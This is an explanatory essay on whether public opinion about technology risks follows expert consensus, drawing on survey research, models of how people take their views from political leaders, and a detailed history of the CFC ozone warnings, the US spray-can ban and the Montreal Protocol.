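# Does public opinion on technology risks follow expert consensus? Evidence from ozone, climate change and AI

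## What would it mean for the public to follow the experts?

Public opinion on technology risks covers what ordinary people know and believe about the dangers of new products and industries, and what they want done about them. Researchers study it mainly through surveys, and much of their work is about whether the public comes to see a technology as dangerous once scientists agree that it is.

The two best-known cases are environmental. In the 1970s chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could deplete the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit them. Climate scientists have warned about greenhouse gases for decades, often through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. In the newer case of artificial intelligence, prominent researchers and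 company heads now warn that advanced systems could cause severe harm, but how far experts agree is disputed.

The public has come to agree with experts on some risks. Hochschild (2012) reports in *Should the Mass Public Follow Elite Opinion?* that the share of Americans who linked smoking to cancer rose from about half to nearly all between 1960 and 1990. By contrast, she put global warming among the issues on which knowledgeable people largely agree but the public has not followed them.

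An expert consensus is broad agreement among researchers qualified on a question, as shown by assessments, literature reviews or surveys of the field. To follow that consensus, public opinion has to move towards the experts' position after they reach it, and because they reached it. Polls can establish the direction and timing of a shift in opinion reasonably well, but they are much weaker evidence of its cause.

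### Five things a survey can measure

"Public opinion" on a risk may refer to any of five things, and the answers need not move together.

| Measure | What it records | A typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Whether people have heard of the risk | How much have you heard about climate change? |
| Belief | Whether people think the risk is real, and what they think causes it | Is human activity warming the planet? |
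| Concern | How worried people say they are | How much do you personally worry about it? |
| Support for policy | Whether people favour a particular remedy | Do you favour or oppose a tax on emissions? |
| Salience | How high the issue ranks among the things people think about or vote on | Which issue matters most to your vote? |

Guber (2017), in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*, concluded from a review of American research that awareness of a problem does not automatically lead to concern, salience or policy preferences. Awareness does not guarantee understanding either. More than half of the respondents to a large US survey in 2000 thought that a hole in the Earth's atmosphere caused the greenhouse effect, confusing two environmental problems they had heard of. People can also believe a problem is real without treating it as a priority. When Gallup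 asked Americans in March 2016 how much they worried about various environmental problems, global warming came last, below water pollution and the loss of rain forests. It ranked lower still when compared with the economy or health care.

Researchers mix these measures too. *Judgments and beliefs about climate change* (Hilbig, 2024) describes a literature that ranges from judgments of truth to attitudes about risk to predictions of the future. Someone can believe everything in an IPCC report and still vote based on the price of petrol, so readers need to check which measure is behind any claim that the public "accepts" a warning.

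### Learning from scientists

The simplest account is that people hold mistaken views because they lack information, and correct those views as they receive it. Scholars call this the knowledge deficit model. *Learning to support science* describes the model as a chain in which formal education raises scientific knowledge, which in turn raises support for science.

If people learn from scientists, opinion should shift gradually, some time after the findings come out, and in the same direction among all groups. A change of government should make no difference. Attentive citizens should move first because the news reaches them first. Attentive Democrats and attentive Republicans should end up with similar views, while inattentive people in both parties lag. In an experiment, people who read a consensus message (a statement of what share of scientists agree) should move towards the scientists'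 view, whichever party they belong to. The effect should be largest among those whose perceived consensus (their own guess at that share) was too low.

Smoking in the United States fits the idea of a public following experts well. The Surgeon General's first report on its harms appeared in 1964. Cigarette consumption had peaked the year before at 4,345 per adult and fell to just under 1,700 by 2006. Hochschild notes that heavy smoking declined most among the best educated. But Congress also required warning labels in 1965 and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television in 1969, so smokers who changed their minds may have listened to doctors, the government, or both.

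The learning account has limited statistical support. In *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008) reviewed 193 national surveys from 40 countries and found a small positive correlation between knowing scientific facts and viewing science favourably. The correlation varied little between cultures and more between fields of science. In *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a positive correlation in all but one of 144 countries. These results concern general knowledge of science and general goodwill towards it, and somebody can have plenty of both while rejecting a particular warning. Sturgis and Allum had also concluded that knowledge matters but that the deficit model explains its role too simply.

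### Taking positions from political leaders

Few people have time to judge atmospheric chemistry themselves, so they may look instead for an elite cue, a public signal from a politician, party or other prominent figure about which position to take. An elite cue that carries a party label is called a party cue.

The political scientist John Zaller built the most influential model of this process in 1992. People rarely hold fixed attitudes on specific issues, Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. They construct an answer when somebody asks, out of whatever ideas are most prominent in their minds. His receive-accept-sample model breaks this into steps:

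- **Receive.** The more closely people follow an issue, the more messages about it they take in and understand.
- **Accept.** People resist messages that clash with their political loyalties, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a short teaching summary, states this as the "resistance axiom".
- **Sample.** Faced with a survey question, people average over the considerations that come readily to mind, as lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare put it.

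People who follow politics closely are more likely to receive a political message but less likely to accept one from the opposing party. As a result, moderately attentive people can be the most likely to change their minds, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Democratic leaders issue a warning. A Republican who ignores politics has a 20% chance of receiving it and, because he doesn't notice whose message it is, an 80% chance of accepting it if he receives it. That gives him a 16% chance of changing his mind. For a moderately attentive Republican, the figures might be 60% and 50%, which gives 30%. A highly attentive Republican might have a 95% chance of receiving the warning but only a 10% chance of accepting it, which gives just under 10%.

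Attentive citizens on the side that sends the message lack this resistance and accept nearly everything they hear. So when party leaders disagree, the gap between the parties' supporters should be widest among the best-informed. When leaders of both parties agree, the best-informed supporters of both should change their opinions the most, and in the same direction.

Zaller's favourite evidence comes from the Vietnam War. Between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed liberals grew more supportive of the war because the dominant message was prowar. Highly informed liberals, who had also picked up a weaker antiwar message, turned against it. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012) argues that this crossing pattern links opinion to the flow of messages, which a slow, steady divergence would not.

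The cue account allows public opinion to change very quickly. *The mainstream and polarization effects* (Zaller, 1992) describes what happened when President Nixon reversed his administration's policy and announced wage and price controls on television in late summer 1971. A survey of political activists was already under way, and it showed support for controls among Republican activists jumping from 37% to 82% virtually overnight. The public as a whole moved by about 10 points over the following weeks, although nothing new had been discovered about inflation.

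Well-informed Americans also hold sets of opinions with no obvious logical link. Among the best-informed quarter of voters in a 2008 survey, 63% of those who wanted to pull out of Iraq favoured government action on global warming, compared with 11% of those who wanted to stay. Zaller admits that a single survey cannot rule out that these voters reasoned independently from shared values, but he finds cue-taking far more plausible.

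If the cue account is right, experiments should find that Republicans support the same proposal more when a Republican endorses it. A Democratic endorsement might even cause a backlash, in which Republicans move away from the position because the other party holds it. A message from scientists alone should have less effect, particularly where party leaders have already taken sides.

In the 1992 book, Zaller imagined a country called Purple Land, where science-minded experts start the process and politicians pass on their conclusions. He later withdrew that part of the model, writing that interest groups, activists and ambitious politicians do more than scientists to put new issues on party agendas, and that "science-minded elites are not the top". An expert warning may therefore reach the public intact, reach only one party, or not reach the public at all, depending on what politicians do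 with it. Zaller also came to doubt how much opinion that follows politicians' cues matters, because Gabriel Lenz found that partisans adopt their leaders' positions but give them little weight when they vote.

### Reacting to events, experience and values

People also form opinions from their own experience of droughts, accidents and wars, and from values they did not get from scientists or politicians. Guber cites climate research finding that people judge the climate by recent weather, and that those who live far from the coast are less likely to feel vulnerable to climate change. In one study, even the temperature of the room where people filled in the questionnaire affected how many said they believed in climate change.

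If experience drives opinion, opinion should jump after a disaster or a hot summer, regardless of when scientists publish, and may sink back as the memory fades. Inattentive citizens should react about as strongly as attentive ones, because people can notice a flood without following the news. If values drive opinion, it should barely move, and people should divide more by, for example, religion or attitude to government regulation than by how closely they follow politics. In either case, experiments that tell people about a scientific consensus or a party endorsement should have little effect, while changing what people experience or tying the risk to something they already care about should have more.

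Abortion is the classic example of an opinion that leaders find hard to shift. A study by Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, which Zaller quotes, followed the same Americans from 1982 to 1997. Their answers on abortion at the two dates correlated at 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Party identification, the usual benchmark for a stable attitude, correlated at 0.63.

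In practice, it is hard to tell whether the public is responding to events or to cues from elites. After Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations in February 2003 that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction, American support for an invasion rose. Doubts spread that summer, when no weapons had turned up, and by November over half of Americans thought President Bush had lied or hidden important facts. The failure to find weapons may have changed people's minds. But politicians had also become more divided by then, as Hochschild points out, so the public may just have been responding to a second message from elites.

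Politicians who appear to lead public opinion can also be partly following it, when they decide what to say by anticipating how voters will react. President Kennedy told a journalist in 1963 that he could not give up Vietnam to the communists and still win re-election, although polls at the time showed no deep commitment to Vietnam among voters. He was responding to what the political scientist V. O. Key called latent opinion, the view voters will hold at the next election, after they have seen a policy's consequences and the other party has attacked it.

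### What a national average can hide

In a hypothetical country with two parties of equal size, 50% of each party's members believe that a risk is real. A few years later, 75% of one party and 25% of the other believe it. The national average is still 50%, so someone who looked only at the average would conclude that nothing had changed. But the partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between the parties on the same question, has grown from zero to 50. If both parties had learned from scientists and risen to 75%, the average would have risen too, and the gap would have stayed at zero.

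American opinion on climate looks much like the split version. In 2016, 37% of Americans told Gallup they worried "a great deal" about global warming, which Guber describes as not appreciably different from 1989. Yet in 2015, 89% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected global warming to happen within their lifetime. The two results are only loosely comparable, since one question measures concern and the other belief, but they show that a steady national figure may hide wide disagreement.

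A partisan gap can also mislead because people sometimes change parties to suit their opinions. Suppose each party in the example starts with 50 believers and 50 sceptics. If 25 sceptics move from the first party to the second and 25 believers move the other way, the first party will have 75% believers and the second 25%. These are the same percentages as in the earlier version of the example, but nobody has changed their mind about the risk. Research on abortion found that some well-informed Americans who cared strongly about the issue switched parties when they disliked their party's position. Only a panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, can distinguish changes of opinion from changes of party.

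### Why polls from different years are hard to compare

The wording and format of a question can change poll results more than a decade of real change in opinion might. In September 2018, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania asked 7,019 American adults about human-caused climate change, using eight question formats. Depending on the format, the share who believed in it ranged from 50% to 71% overall and from 29% to 61% among Republicans, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Do Most Americans Believe in Human-Caused Climate Change?*. The sample was not representative, so neither end of the range is a reliable national estimate, but the spread between formats is still useful.

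The biggest influence on the results was whether people chose between statements or rated their agreement with one. Some respondents agree with almost anything, a habit researchers call acquiescence bias. Suppose 10% of a sample always agree, and 40% of the rest believe that a risk is real. If the survey states that the risk is real, 46% will agree (the 10% plus 36% from the others). If it states that the risk is not real, 64% will agree, so only 36% will appear to believe in the risk. A pollster who reversed the statement between two surveys would report a ten-point shift although no one had changed their mind. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* adds that less educated and less informed people are more prone to agree, so the bias can also distort comparisons between attentive and inattentive citizens.

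Wording may change the partisan gap. *Questionnaire Design Effects in Climate Surveys* (Schwarz, 2014) reports that in a 2012 experiment with 2,041 Democrats and Republicans, fewer Republicans believed in "global warming" than in "climate change", while Democrats' belief did not depend on the term. The answer options also matter. *Assessing climate change beliefs* (Greenhill, Leviston and colleagues) compared four established questions about the cause of climate change and found that those without an option for an equal mix of natural and human causes produced different results.

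Chen, MacInnis and colleagues (2021), in *Public opinion on climate change in the USA*, ran 110 experiments on the order and wording of climate questions in random-sample telephone surveys. Of 144 statistical tests, 22% showed a significant effect, which fell to between 7% and 9% after they corrected for the number of tests. The effects were usually small. These results suggest that climate opinion is firmer than the most alarming examples imply. They do not contradict the Annenberg finding about answer formats, because most of the changes tested were modest, such as adding the word "slowly" or reversing two answers. Wording may matter more for a technology that people have only begun to hear about. Chen and colleagues cite a long-standing view among survey researchers that wording matters most where attitudes are least formed.

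Measures of salience are especially sensitive to question format. After the 2008 presidential election, 58% of voters who chose from a list picked the economy as the issue most important to their vote, but only 35% of those who answered in their own words named it. For any comparison over time, Pew Research Center advises keeping the wording identical and asking the question at a similar point in the questionnaire. Pew's own move from telephone interviews to an online panel between about 2014 and 2020 complicated some of its trends.

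### Why two rising lines do not settle the matter

Even a perfect series of polls would not show whether experts changed public opinion. If scientific agreement and public concern both rise for twenty years, scientists may have persuaded the public. But hotter summers may have influenced both groups, or public alarm may have led governments to fund more research that produced firmer conclusions. The two trends could also be unrelated, since almost any two things that grow over the same decades will correlate.

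Better evidence comes from timing and comparison. The surveys around Nixon's speech are persuasive because they measured opinion just before and just after one identifiable event, and because Republican activists, whose leader had changed position, moved far more than Democratic activists, most of whom already favoured controls. Researchers have looked for similar sequences in climate opinion, and have run experiments that randomly assign who reads a consensus message. These experiments can show that a message changes the opinions of people who have just read it in a survey, but not that the same message changed a country's opinion over thirty years.

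## Why did Americans give up spray cans before the science was settled?

In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs, which were used in spray cans, could destroy ozone. American use of the gases fell sharply in 1975. The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, did not publish its assessment until 1976, and a federal ban on most CFC sprays began in 1978.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

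Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of the usual two. High in the atmosphere, in the stratosphere, it absorbs nearly all of the sun's most harmful ultraviolet radiation. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, wanted to know what happened to CFCs after they left spray cans and refrigerators. In June 1974 they proposed the following process in the journal Nature:

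1. CFCs react with almost nothing and barely dissolve in water, so rain and oceans do not remove them. Molina and Rowland calculated that they would last between 40 and 150 years.
2. The gases drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂).
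4. The chlorine monoxide meets a single oxygen atom. The two oxygen atoms join up, and the chlorine is free again (ClO + O → Cl + O₂).
5. The chlorine attacks another ozone molecule. The cycle repeats until the chlorine ends up in a more stable compound, such as hydrogen chloride, and sinks back to the lower atmosphere.

One chlorine atom can therefore destroy roughly 10,000 ozone molecules, according to Resources' *Aerosol Sprays Timing the Phaseout*, an article from a Washington research institute. Because the gases take years to drift upwards, the damage would keep growing for some time after emissions stopped.

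All of this came from laboratory measurements and a simple model of the atmosphere. Nobody had yet detected any loss of ozone caused by CFCs.

### What happened to sales

In November 1974 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to ban CFC sprays immediately. Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975) covered the petition and a forecast by Michael McElroy of Harvard that the ozone layer would shrink by 10% within 15 years if CFC use continued at the same rate. A month before the petition, a National Academy panel had urged only an extensive investigation.

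The story was easy to tell because it connected an object in most bathrooms to skin cancer. It soon reached television, where a husband in the comedy *All in the Family* picks up his wife's hair spray and calls it a killer. In October 1975, Physics Today's *Fluorocarbons and the stratosphere* described a widespread reaction, with environmentalists calling for a ban, legislators holding hearings and manufacturers defending their products.

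Worldwide use of CFCs had been growing by about 10% a year, but between 1974 and 1975 it fell by about 15%, which Resources attributed to "adverse publicity". All of the decrease was in the United States. Since Americans accounted for about half of world use, their use must have dropped by roughly 30% in a year. The fall continued in 1976.

Some manufacturers also moved early. In June 1975 Johnson Wax, the country's fifth-largest maker of aerosols, announced that it would stop using CFCs. SC Johnson's *CFCs Out of Aerosol*, the company's own history, describes the decision as a shock to the chemical industry. The change also cost the company fairly little, because CFCs propelled less than 5% of its American aerosol business. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, instead asked for more time. But a witness at a hearing recorded in the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Environment & Public Resources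 Committee Minutes* (1975) said that DuPont would withdraw the products if studies showed that they harmed ozone.

CFC releases from aerosols fell by about two-fifths before the ban, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave these figures in a press release, *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), issued on the day the ban began.

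Many Americans seem to have kept buying sprays while manufacturers changed what was inside them, so we cannot conclude that two-fifths of Americans had stopped using sprays. The share of aerosol products that contained CFCs fell from 50% in 1974 to 29% in 1977. If the total number of cans had stayed the same, this would have cut the number of CFC cans by 42%, about as much as the fall in the weight of gas. The match is only rough because the two sets of figures start a year apart and count different things.

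The recession of 1974–75 also reduced demand, and the main replacement gases were cheaper than CFCs. The publicity probably mattered a good deal, because a decade of growth ended so abruptly, but nobody can say exactly how much of the fall it caused. Sales figures also do not show what buyers believed, or whether Democrats and Republicans reacted alike.

### The Academy's report and the ban

Government officials acted more slowly than shoppers. In June 1975 a federal task force found "legitimate cause for serious concern", but recommended that agencies wait to see whether the Academy agreed before restricting CFCs. The following month the CPSC rejected the environmentalists' petition, citing insufficient evidence, according to a timeline in NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. By then only Oregon had banned CFC sprays. Doubts about the theory continued into 1976, when *Aerosol danger in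 doubt*, a news dispatch from Washington, reported a weekly newspaper's suggestion that the threat might be a myth.

The Academy finally reported in September 1976. Its committee supported the theory and estimated that if CFC releases continued at the 1973 rate, they would eventually destroy between 2% and 20% of the ozone, most likely about 7%. The loss would reach only 3.5% after 50 years, a much less alarming forecast than McElroy's 10% in 15 years.

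The committee also acknowledged that nobody could yet check the theory against measurements of total ozone. Past releases should already have caused a loss of about 0.5%, but ozone levels naturally vary by as much as 5% in either direction.

The committee's policy advice could be read either way. It said that some regulation was almost certain to be necessary, but not yet. Delaying a halving of CFC use from 1977 to 1979 would change the loss of ozone at any later date by no more than a sixth of one per cent. On the same day, the New York Times ran the headline "Scientists Back New Aerosol Curbs to Protect Ozone in Atmosphere" and the Washington Post ran "Aerosol Ban Opposed by Science Unit". TIME's *Ozone Alert* told readers that they might soon have to learn to live without spray cans.

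Federal agencies acted without taking the two years the committee had offered them. Within about a month, the Food and Drug Administration and the EPA announced plans to phase out CFC sprays, and in November the CPSC granted the petition it had earlier rejected. The three agencies issued their final orders in March 1978. Manufacturers had to stop making CFCs for most aerosols on 15 October 1978 and stop filling cans with them two months later. Shipments between states ended in April 1979. The rules exempted some medical inhalers and other uses the agencies considered essential.

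In the conventional account of the response to ozone depletion, which Pielke describes in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, scientists became certain, the public learned of their findings and demanded action, and governments responded. Americans' move away from spray cans does not fit the first half of that account, because CFC use fell the year before the Academy reported, while scientists and manufacturers were still arguing about the theory.

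Consumers gave up spray cans after a warning from experts, before there was an expert consensus. Molina and Rowland were qualified chemists writing in a leading journal, and the task force found in 1975 that nobody had seriously challenged their theory. The Academy's endorsement seems to have mattered more to the regulators, since CPSC and the other two agencies presented their plans as a response to its report. By then a large part of the market had changed, which must have made a ban easier to impose.

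Direct experience cannot explain the consumers' reaction, because there was no ozone loss for anyone to notice. The learning account from the previous section explains more of it, since people changed their behaviour after hearing a scientific claim. But under that account, opinion should shift gradually as findings accumulate, and American consumers reacted within about a year to a single, disputed theory.

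### Why it was easy to switch

Shoppers could sensibly give up spray cans without being convinced by the theory. Someone who thought it had only a one in five chance of being right could switch to a roll-on deodorant, which did the same job, and lose almost nothing if the scientists were wrong. The fall in spray-can sales is therefore weak evidence of how many Americans believed the warning.

CFCs made good propellants because they do not burn, have no smell, are among the least toxic chemicals in use, and produce a fine, even spray. Among the alternatives, hydrocarbons cost less but catch fire easily, compressed gases lose pressure as the can empties, and hand pumps spray unevenly. For hair spray and deodorant, most people could live with these drawbacks. When the ban began, the EPA predicted that consumers might not notice any difference in their sprays, because so many producers had already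 switched.

Official estimates put the cost to the aerosol industry at a modest $169 million to $267 million a year for four years, while consumers might save between $58 million and $240 million. Cheaper hydrocarbon propellants did save money, with the US economy saving $165 million in 1983 alone.

CFCs were much harder to replace in refrigeration. In 1975 the industry knew of no suitable substitute for most refrigerators and air conditioners, and the Department of Commerce warned that a near-total ban on CFCs could affect more than 466,000 jobs in that sector. The government left these uses alone. It even allowed CFCs to remain in some sprays as solvents or active ingredients, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)*. Chlorine from a refrigerator damages ozone as much as chlorine from a can of hair spray, so the difference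 in treatment came from how hard it was to do without CFCs in each use.

There was also a reasonable case for starting with sprays. They release all their gas in normal use, whereas a refrigerator keeps its gas sealed in. Deodorants, antiperspirants and hair products accounted for over half of worldwide releases, and home refrigeration for less than 1%.

### The same science in Western Europe

European governments had access to the same research, but most did much less. Sweden announced a ban in January 1978 (Today in Conservation, *Sweden Bans CFCs in Aerosols (1978)*, 2018), before the American rules were final, but the ban took effect only in mid-1979. Norway followed with its own ban, and the Netherlands required warning labels. Britain and France, both major producers, resisted any controls.

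The size of the forecast loss does not explain this difference. In April 1976 a British government report projected that CFCs could destroy 8% of the ozone over 100 years, slightly more than the American Academy's best estimate, but British officials did not consider such a loss significant. Hans Kornberg, who chaired the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, said there was "certainly no need for panic". He argued that the extra ultraviolet radiation over the next ten years would at worst be like the increase a person would get by moving from the north of Scotland to the south of England.

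Britain and France also had more to lose economically than the United States. In 1976 aerosols made up 73% of sales of the two main CFCs in the European Economic Community, compared with 48% in the United States. Britain exported £70 million worth of CFCs in 1975, and a minister warned that year that an aerosol ban would hurt the balance of payments. Some officials also suspected American motives. A few years earlier, American scientists had warned that supersonic aircraft would damage the ozone layer, and the British and French had just built one, Concorde.

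The British public may also have reacted less strongly, although the evidence is thin. When Johnson Wax dropped CFCs in the United States, it kept them in its British products, and an observer at the time attributed this partly to a weaker public reaction in Britain. But 20% of the company's British aerosol business used CFCs, so cost could explain the decision just as well.

In 1980 the European Community agreed to freeze its capacity to produce the two main CFCs and to cut their use in aerosols by 30% from the 1976 level by the end of 1981. This required little effort because CFC sales for aerosols had already fallen by more than 28%, mainly because of West Germany. The European record shows that the same research can lead to very different policies, but not how much of the difference came from public opinion, because industry, trade and official attitudes also differed.

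### The forecasts fall and attention fades

After the American ban, the Academy revised its estimate of the eventual loss of ozone three times.

| Academy report | Projected eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 2–20%, most likely about 7% |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

The 1979 estimate was more than double the previous one, and the Academy now advised against waiting. The EPA considered extending its controls to refrigerants, foams and solvents. In September 1980 producers and users of CFCs formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose this, arguing that 260,000 businesses, most of them small, depended on the gases. Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981 and soon required a cost-benefit analysis of every major new regulation. Anne Gorsuch, his first head of the EPA, called the ozone theory "highly controversial", and the agency did not extend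 the ban.

Forecasts of ozone loss then fell as scientists improved their models and measurements. In 1984 James Lovelock, the British scientist who first detected CFCs in the atmosphere, doubted that politicians would have legislated against CFC emissions if they had known in 1975 what scientists had learned since.

Polls suggest that ordinary Americans had stopped thinking much about ozone depletion by the mid-1980s. Kasperson reports in *Climate Change, The Media, and Public Awareness* that when pollsters asked people to name their environmental concerns in 1983, 1984 and 1985, ozone depletion did not make the list in any year. Air pollution came first, followed by water pollution and radioactive and toxic waste. Such questions measure which issues come to mind, so the result does not mean that Americans had stopped believing CFCs were harmful. The most familiar reminder of the problem,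 the CFC spray can, had largely disappeared from American shops.

The cause of the loss of interest is hard to determine. The forecasts became less alarming at about the same time as the government became less willing to regulate, so the public could have been following the scientists, the politicians or neither.

The change in political climate also affected the search for substitutes. In the 1970s, when producers expected further regulation, the British company ICI spent £5 million on alternatives to CFCs, and DuPont ran its own research programme. The alternatives cost more to make than CFCs, so they would sell only if governments restricted CFCs. Both companies abandoned the work in the early 1980s. Donald Strobach, who directed DuPont's environmental division, said that there had not been enough interest and that a material was no use if no one would buy it.

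## Did public concern bring about the ozone treaty?

In the mid-1980s few Americans were thinking about ozone depletion, and the search for CFC substitutes had stalled. Yet in September 1987 governments meeting in Montreal agreed to cut CFCs by half. Public concern was probably not the main reason. Polls do not show that worry rose before the signing, and the US government had strong reasons of its own to want a treaty. Public opinion may have mattered indirectly, because the American reaction against spray cans in the 1970s led to a ban that later changed what American manufacturers wanted.

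### From Vienna to Montreal

The United States began to press for international controls in 1983 (Sunstein 2007, *Of Montreal and Kyoto*). It asked other countries to copy its ban on CFC sprays, a proposal that would have cost Americans almost nothing. European governments refused, and the talks stalled. The Vienna Convention of 1985 provided for research, monitoring and cooperation but contained no controls (IISD, *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*).

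The same year, a scientific paper reported that the amount of ozone above Antarctica had fallen by 40% between 1957 and 1984. The finding was a complete surprise. A year earlier, the National Academy of Sciences had lowered its forecast of ozone loss. People soon called the thinned region the ozone hole, and by 1987 it had grown to the size of the United States. In 1986 NASA and the World Meteorological Organization published a detailed review of the evidence, which concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large losses of ozone.

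More than 60 countries took part in the Montreal meeting. The treaty required a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998 and a freeze from 1992 on the three main halons, related chemicals that also destroy ozone. Developing countries could increase their use for ten years before making cuts, and countries that did not comply faced trade sanctions.

According to the sociologist Reiner Grundmann's *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists* (2002), scientists still had no commonly accepted explanation for the ozone hole when governments signed the treaty. The Ozone Trends Panel, which NASA had set up to examine the measurements, did not report until March 1988. Sunstein lists its report among the findings that prepared the way for the treaty, but it came out six months after the signing.

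Scholars also give different accounts of what the panel established. Sunstein writes that it identified CFCs as the primary cause of the ozone hole. Grundmann (2018) writes in *Ozone and climate governance* that the panel agreed ozone was declining worldwide but not on the causes. They may both be right, since Sunstein is describing the hole over Antarctica and Grundmann the global decline. Either way, governments committed to halving CFCs before scientists had firmly attributed the observed losses to them.

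### What polls recorded before and after the treaty

If public concern caused the treaty, it must have risen first, but the polls have a gap just before the treaty was signed. As late as 1985, Americans did not mention ozone when pollsters asked them to name their environmental concerns. In the next poll Kasperson reports, conducted by Roper in December 1987 and January 1988, 47% of respondents judged the destruction of the ozone layer to be very serious, compared with 36% for acid rain and 33% for the greenhouse effect.

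Roper asked people to rate a list of 28 hazards instead of asking them to name problems themselves, so concern did not necessarily jump from nothing to 47% in between. An unusually large number of people also answered "don't know".

Roper's interviews took place about three months after the signing, so the treaty may have caused some of the concern. People who heard that President Reagan's government and dozens of others had acted on ozone had a new reason to think it mattered. Another polling firm, Cambridge Reports, found that Americans saw far more danger in global environmental problems in 1989 than in 1987. But they had become more worried about environmental problems of all kinds, and their worry about the greenhouse effect had grown the most.

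Public concern could still have risen in 1986 or early 1987, after news of the hole spread. Sunstein cites a plausible judgement that the discovery "captured the public's imagination". To confirm it, researchers would need responses to the same poll question about ozone from before the discovery and from shortly before the Montreal meeting, and Kasperson does not report any.

### Why the Reagan administration supported a treaty

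Reagan had come to office promising less regulation, and his officials disagreed about how strictly to limit CFCs. The EPA and the State Department wanted large cuts. The Office of Management and Budget, which reviews regulations for the White House, was sceptical, and some officials would accept only a freeze.

Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, became the treaty's best-known opponent. In late May 1987, the Los Angeles Times' *Suggests Wearing Hats, Sunscreen Instead of Saving Ozone Layer* reported that Hodel had offered the cabinet's Domestic Policy Council one possible alternative to curbing CFCs, a government campaign encouraging people to wear hats, sunglasses and sun cream. TIME's *Don Hodel's Ray-Ban Plan* reported that he had also recommended against signing an international agreement. Environmentalists and other officials ridiculed the idea, and Hodel replied that it was only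 one of several options. His exact words remain in dispute. The affair embarrassed the treaty's opponents in Washington, but it is little evidence of what the wider public thought.

A cost-benefit study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers did more to settle the argument. It found that the value of preventing future deaths from skin cancer far exceeded the cost of controlling CFCs, using either the industry's cost estimate or the EPA's. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, called the study a major break. Reagan then overruled the opposition in his cabinet, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), which introduces a set of declassified records. According to the records, George Shultz, the secretary of state, played an especially important role.

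The EPA estimated that without controls, skin cancer caused by ozone loss would kill more than five million Americans by 2165, and that halving CFC use would reduce that number to about 200,000. It put the treaty's benefits to the United States at $3,575 billion and its costs at $21 billion, or about $170 of benefit for every dollar spent.

Most of these benefits lay far in the future, so their estimated value depended heavily on the discount rate, the percentage by which economists reduce a benefit's value for each year of waiting. A $1,000 benefit a century from now is worth about $138 today at a rate of 2% a year, but less than $8 at 5%. Officials chose a relatively low rate, which made the treaty look better. But even a hundredth of the benefits they estimated would have exceeded the costs.

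### How DuPont changed sides

In the 1970s a senior DuPont executive told a Senate panel that the ozone theory was "purely speculative". In 1986 DuPont, still the world's largest CFC producer, supported an international freeze on emissions. It maintained that CFCs posed no imminent danger and presented the freeze as a precaution after the discovery of the ozone hole.

Sunstein considers the full reasons unclear but suggests several. Work on substitutes was by then going well. CFCs were not especially profitable, so defending them may not have been worth the damage to DuPont's reputation. American producers may also have expected to beat their foreign rivals in selling substitutes. DuPont warned that unless as many countries as possible joined a phase-out, other manufacturers could move production to countries outside the agreement. Some Europeans suspected that the Americans had already developed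 substitutes in secret.

Grundmann adds that American producers resented the spray-can ban. They complained that it had given European producers an unfair advantage, and they wanted the same rules to apply to everyone.

Public concern may have influenced the treaty indirectly. The consumer reaction of the 1970s had made it easier to impose the American ban on CFCs in sprays. After the ban, American companies had less to lose from international limits than European companies, which still sold large amounts of CFCs for sprays. If this is right, public opinion influenced the 1987 treaty mainly through the consumer reaction more than ten years earlier.

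Both parties in the Senate strongly supported the treaty. In 1987 the Senate voted 80–2 to ask Reagan to seek an immediate freeze, a prompt cut of at least 50% and the eventual elimination of nearly all ozone-depleting chemicals. It approved the treaty unanimously on 14 March 1988. Senators may have anticipated how voters would react if skin cancer became more common, much as Kennedy anticipated the reaction to losing Vietnam. But they had little reason to vote no, since the treaty was cheap and the largest producer of these chemicals no longer opposed international controls.

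### American leadership and scientific agreement

The United States wanted a cut of 95%, and the European Community wanted only a freeze. Benedick later wrote that few observers in 1986 and 1987 thought governments could agree on strong controls. In February 1987 Winfried Lang, the Austrian diplomat who chaired the talks, said a cut of no more than 10–20% was feasible over the next decade. Seven months later governments agreed on a cut of 50%.

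Grundmann credits American pressure and a small number of outspoken scientists with bringing about the treaty. In *Ozone and climate* (2006), he argues that ambitious environmental agreements depend on countries willing to lead and on what he calls a "climate of expectation", in which the media and the public expect governments to act. In his view, they do not require a scientific consensus. Sherwood Rowland, one of the two chemists who proposed the ozone theory, campaigned publicly for a ban on CFC sprays and later for a general ban. Many of his colleagues considered him an extremist in the 1970s and early 1980s, but the discovery of the ozone hole increased his credibility.

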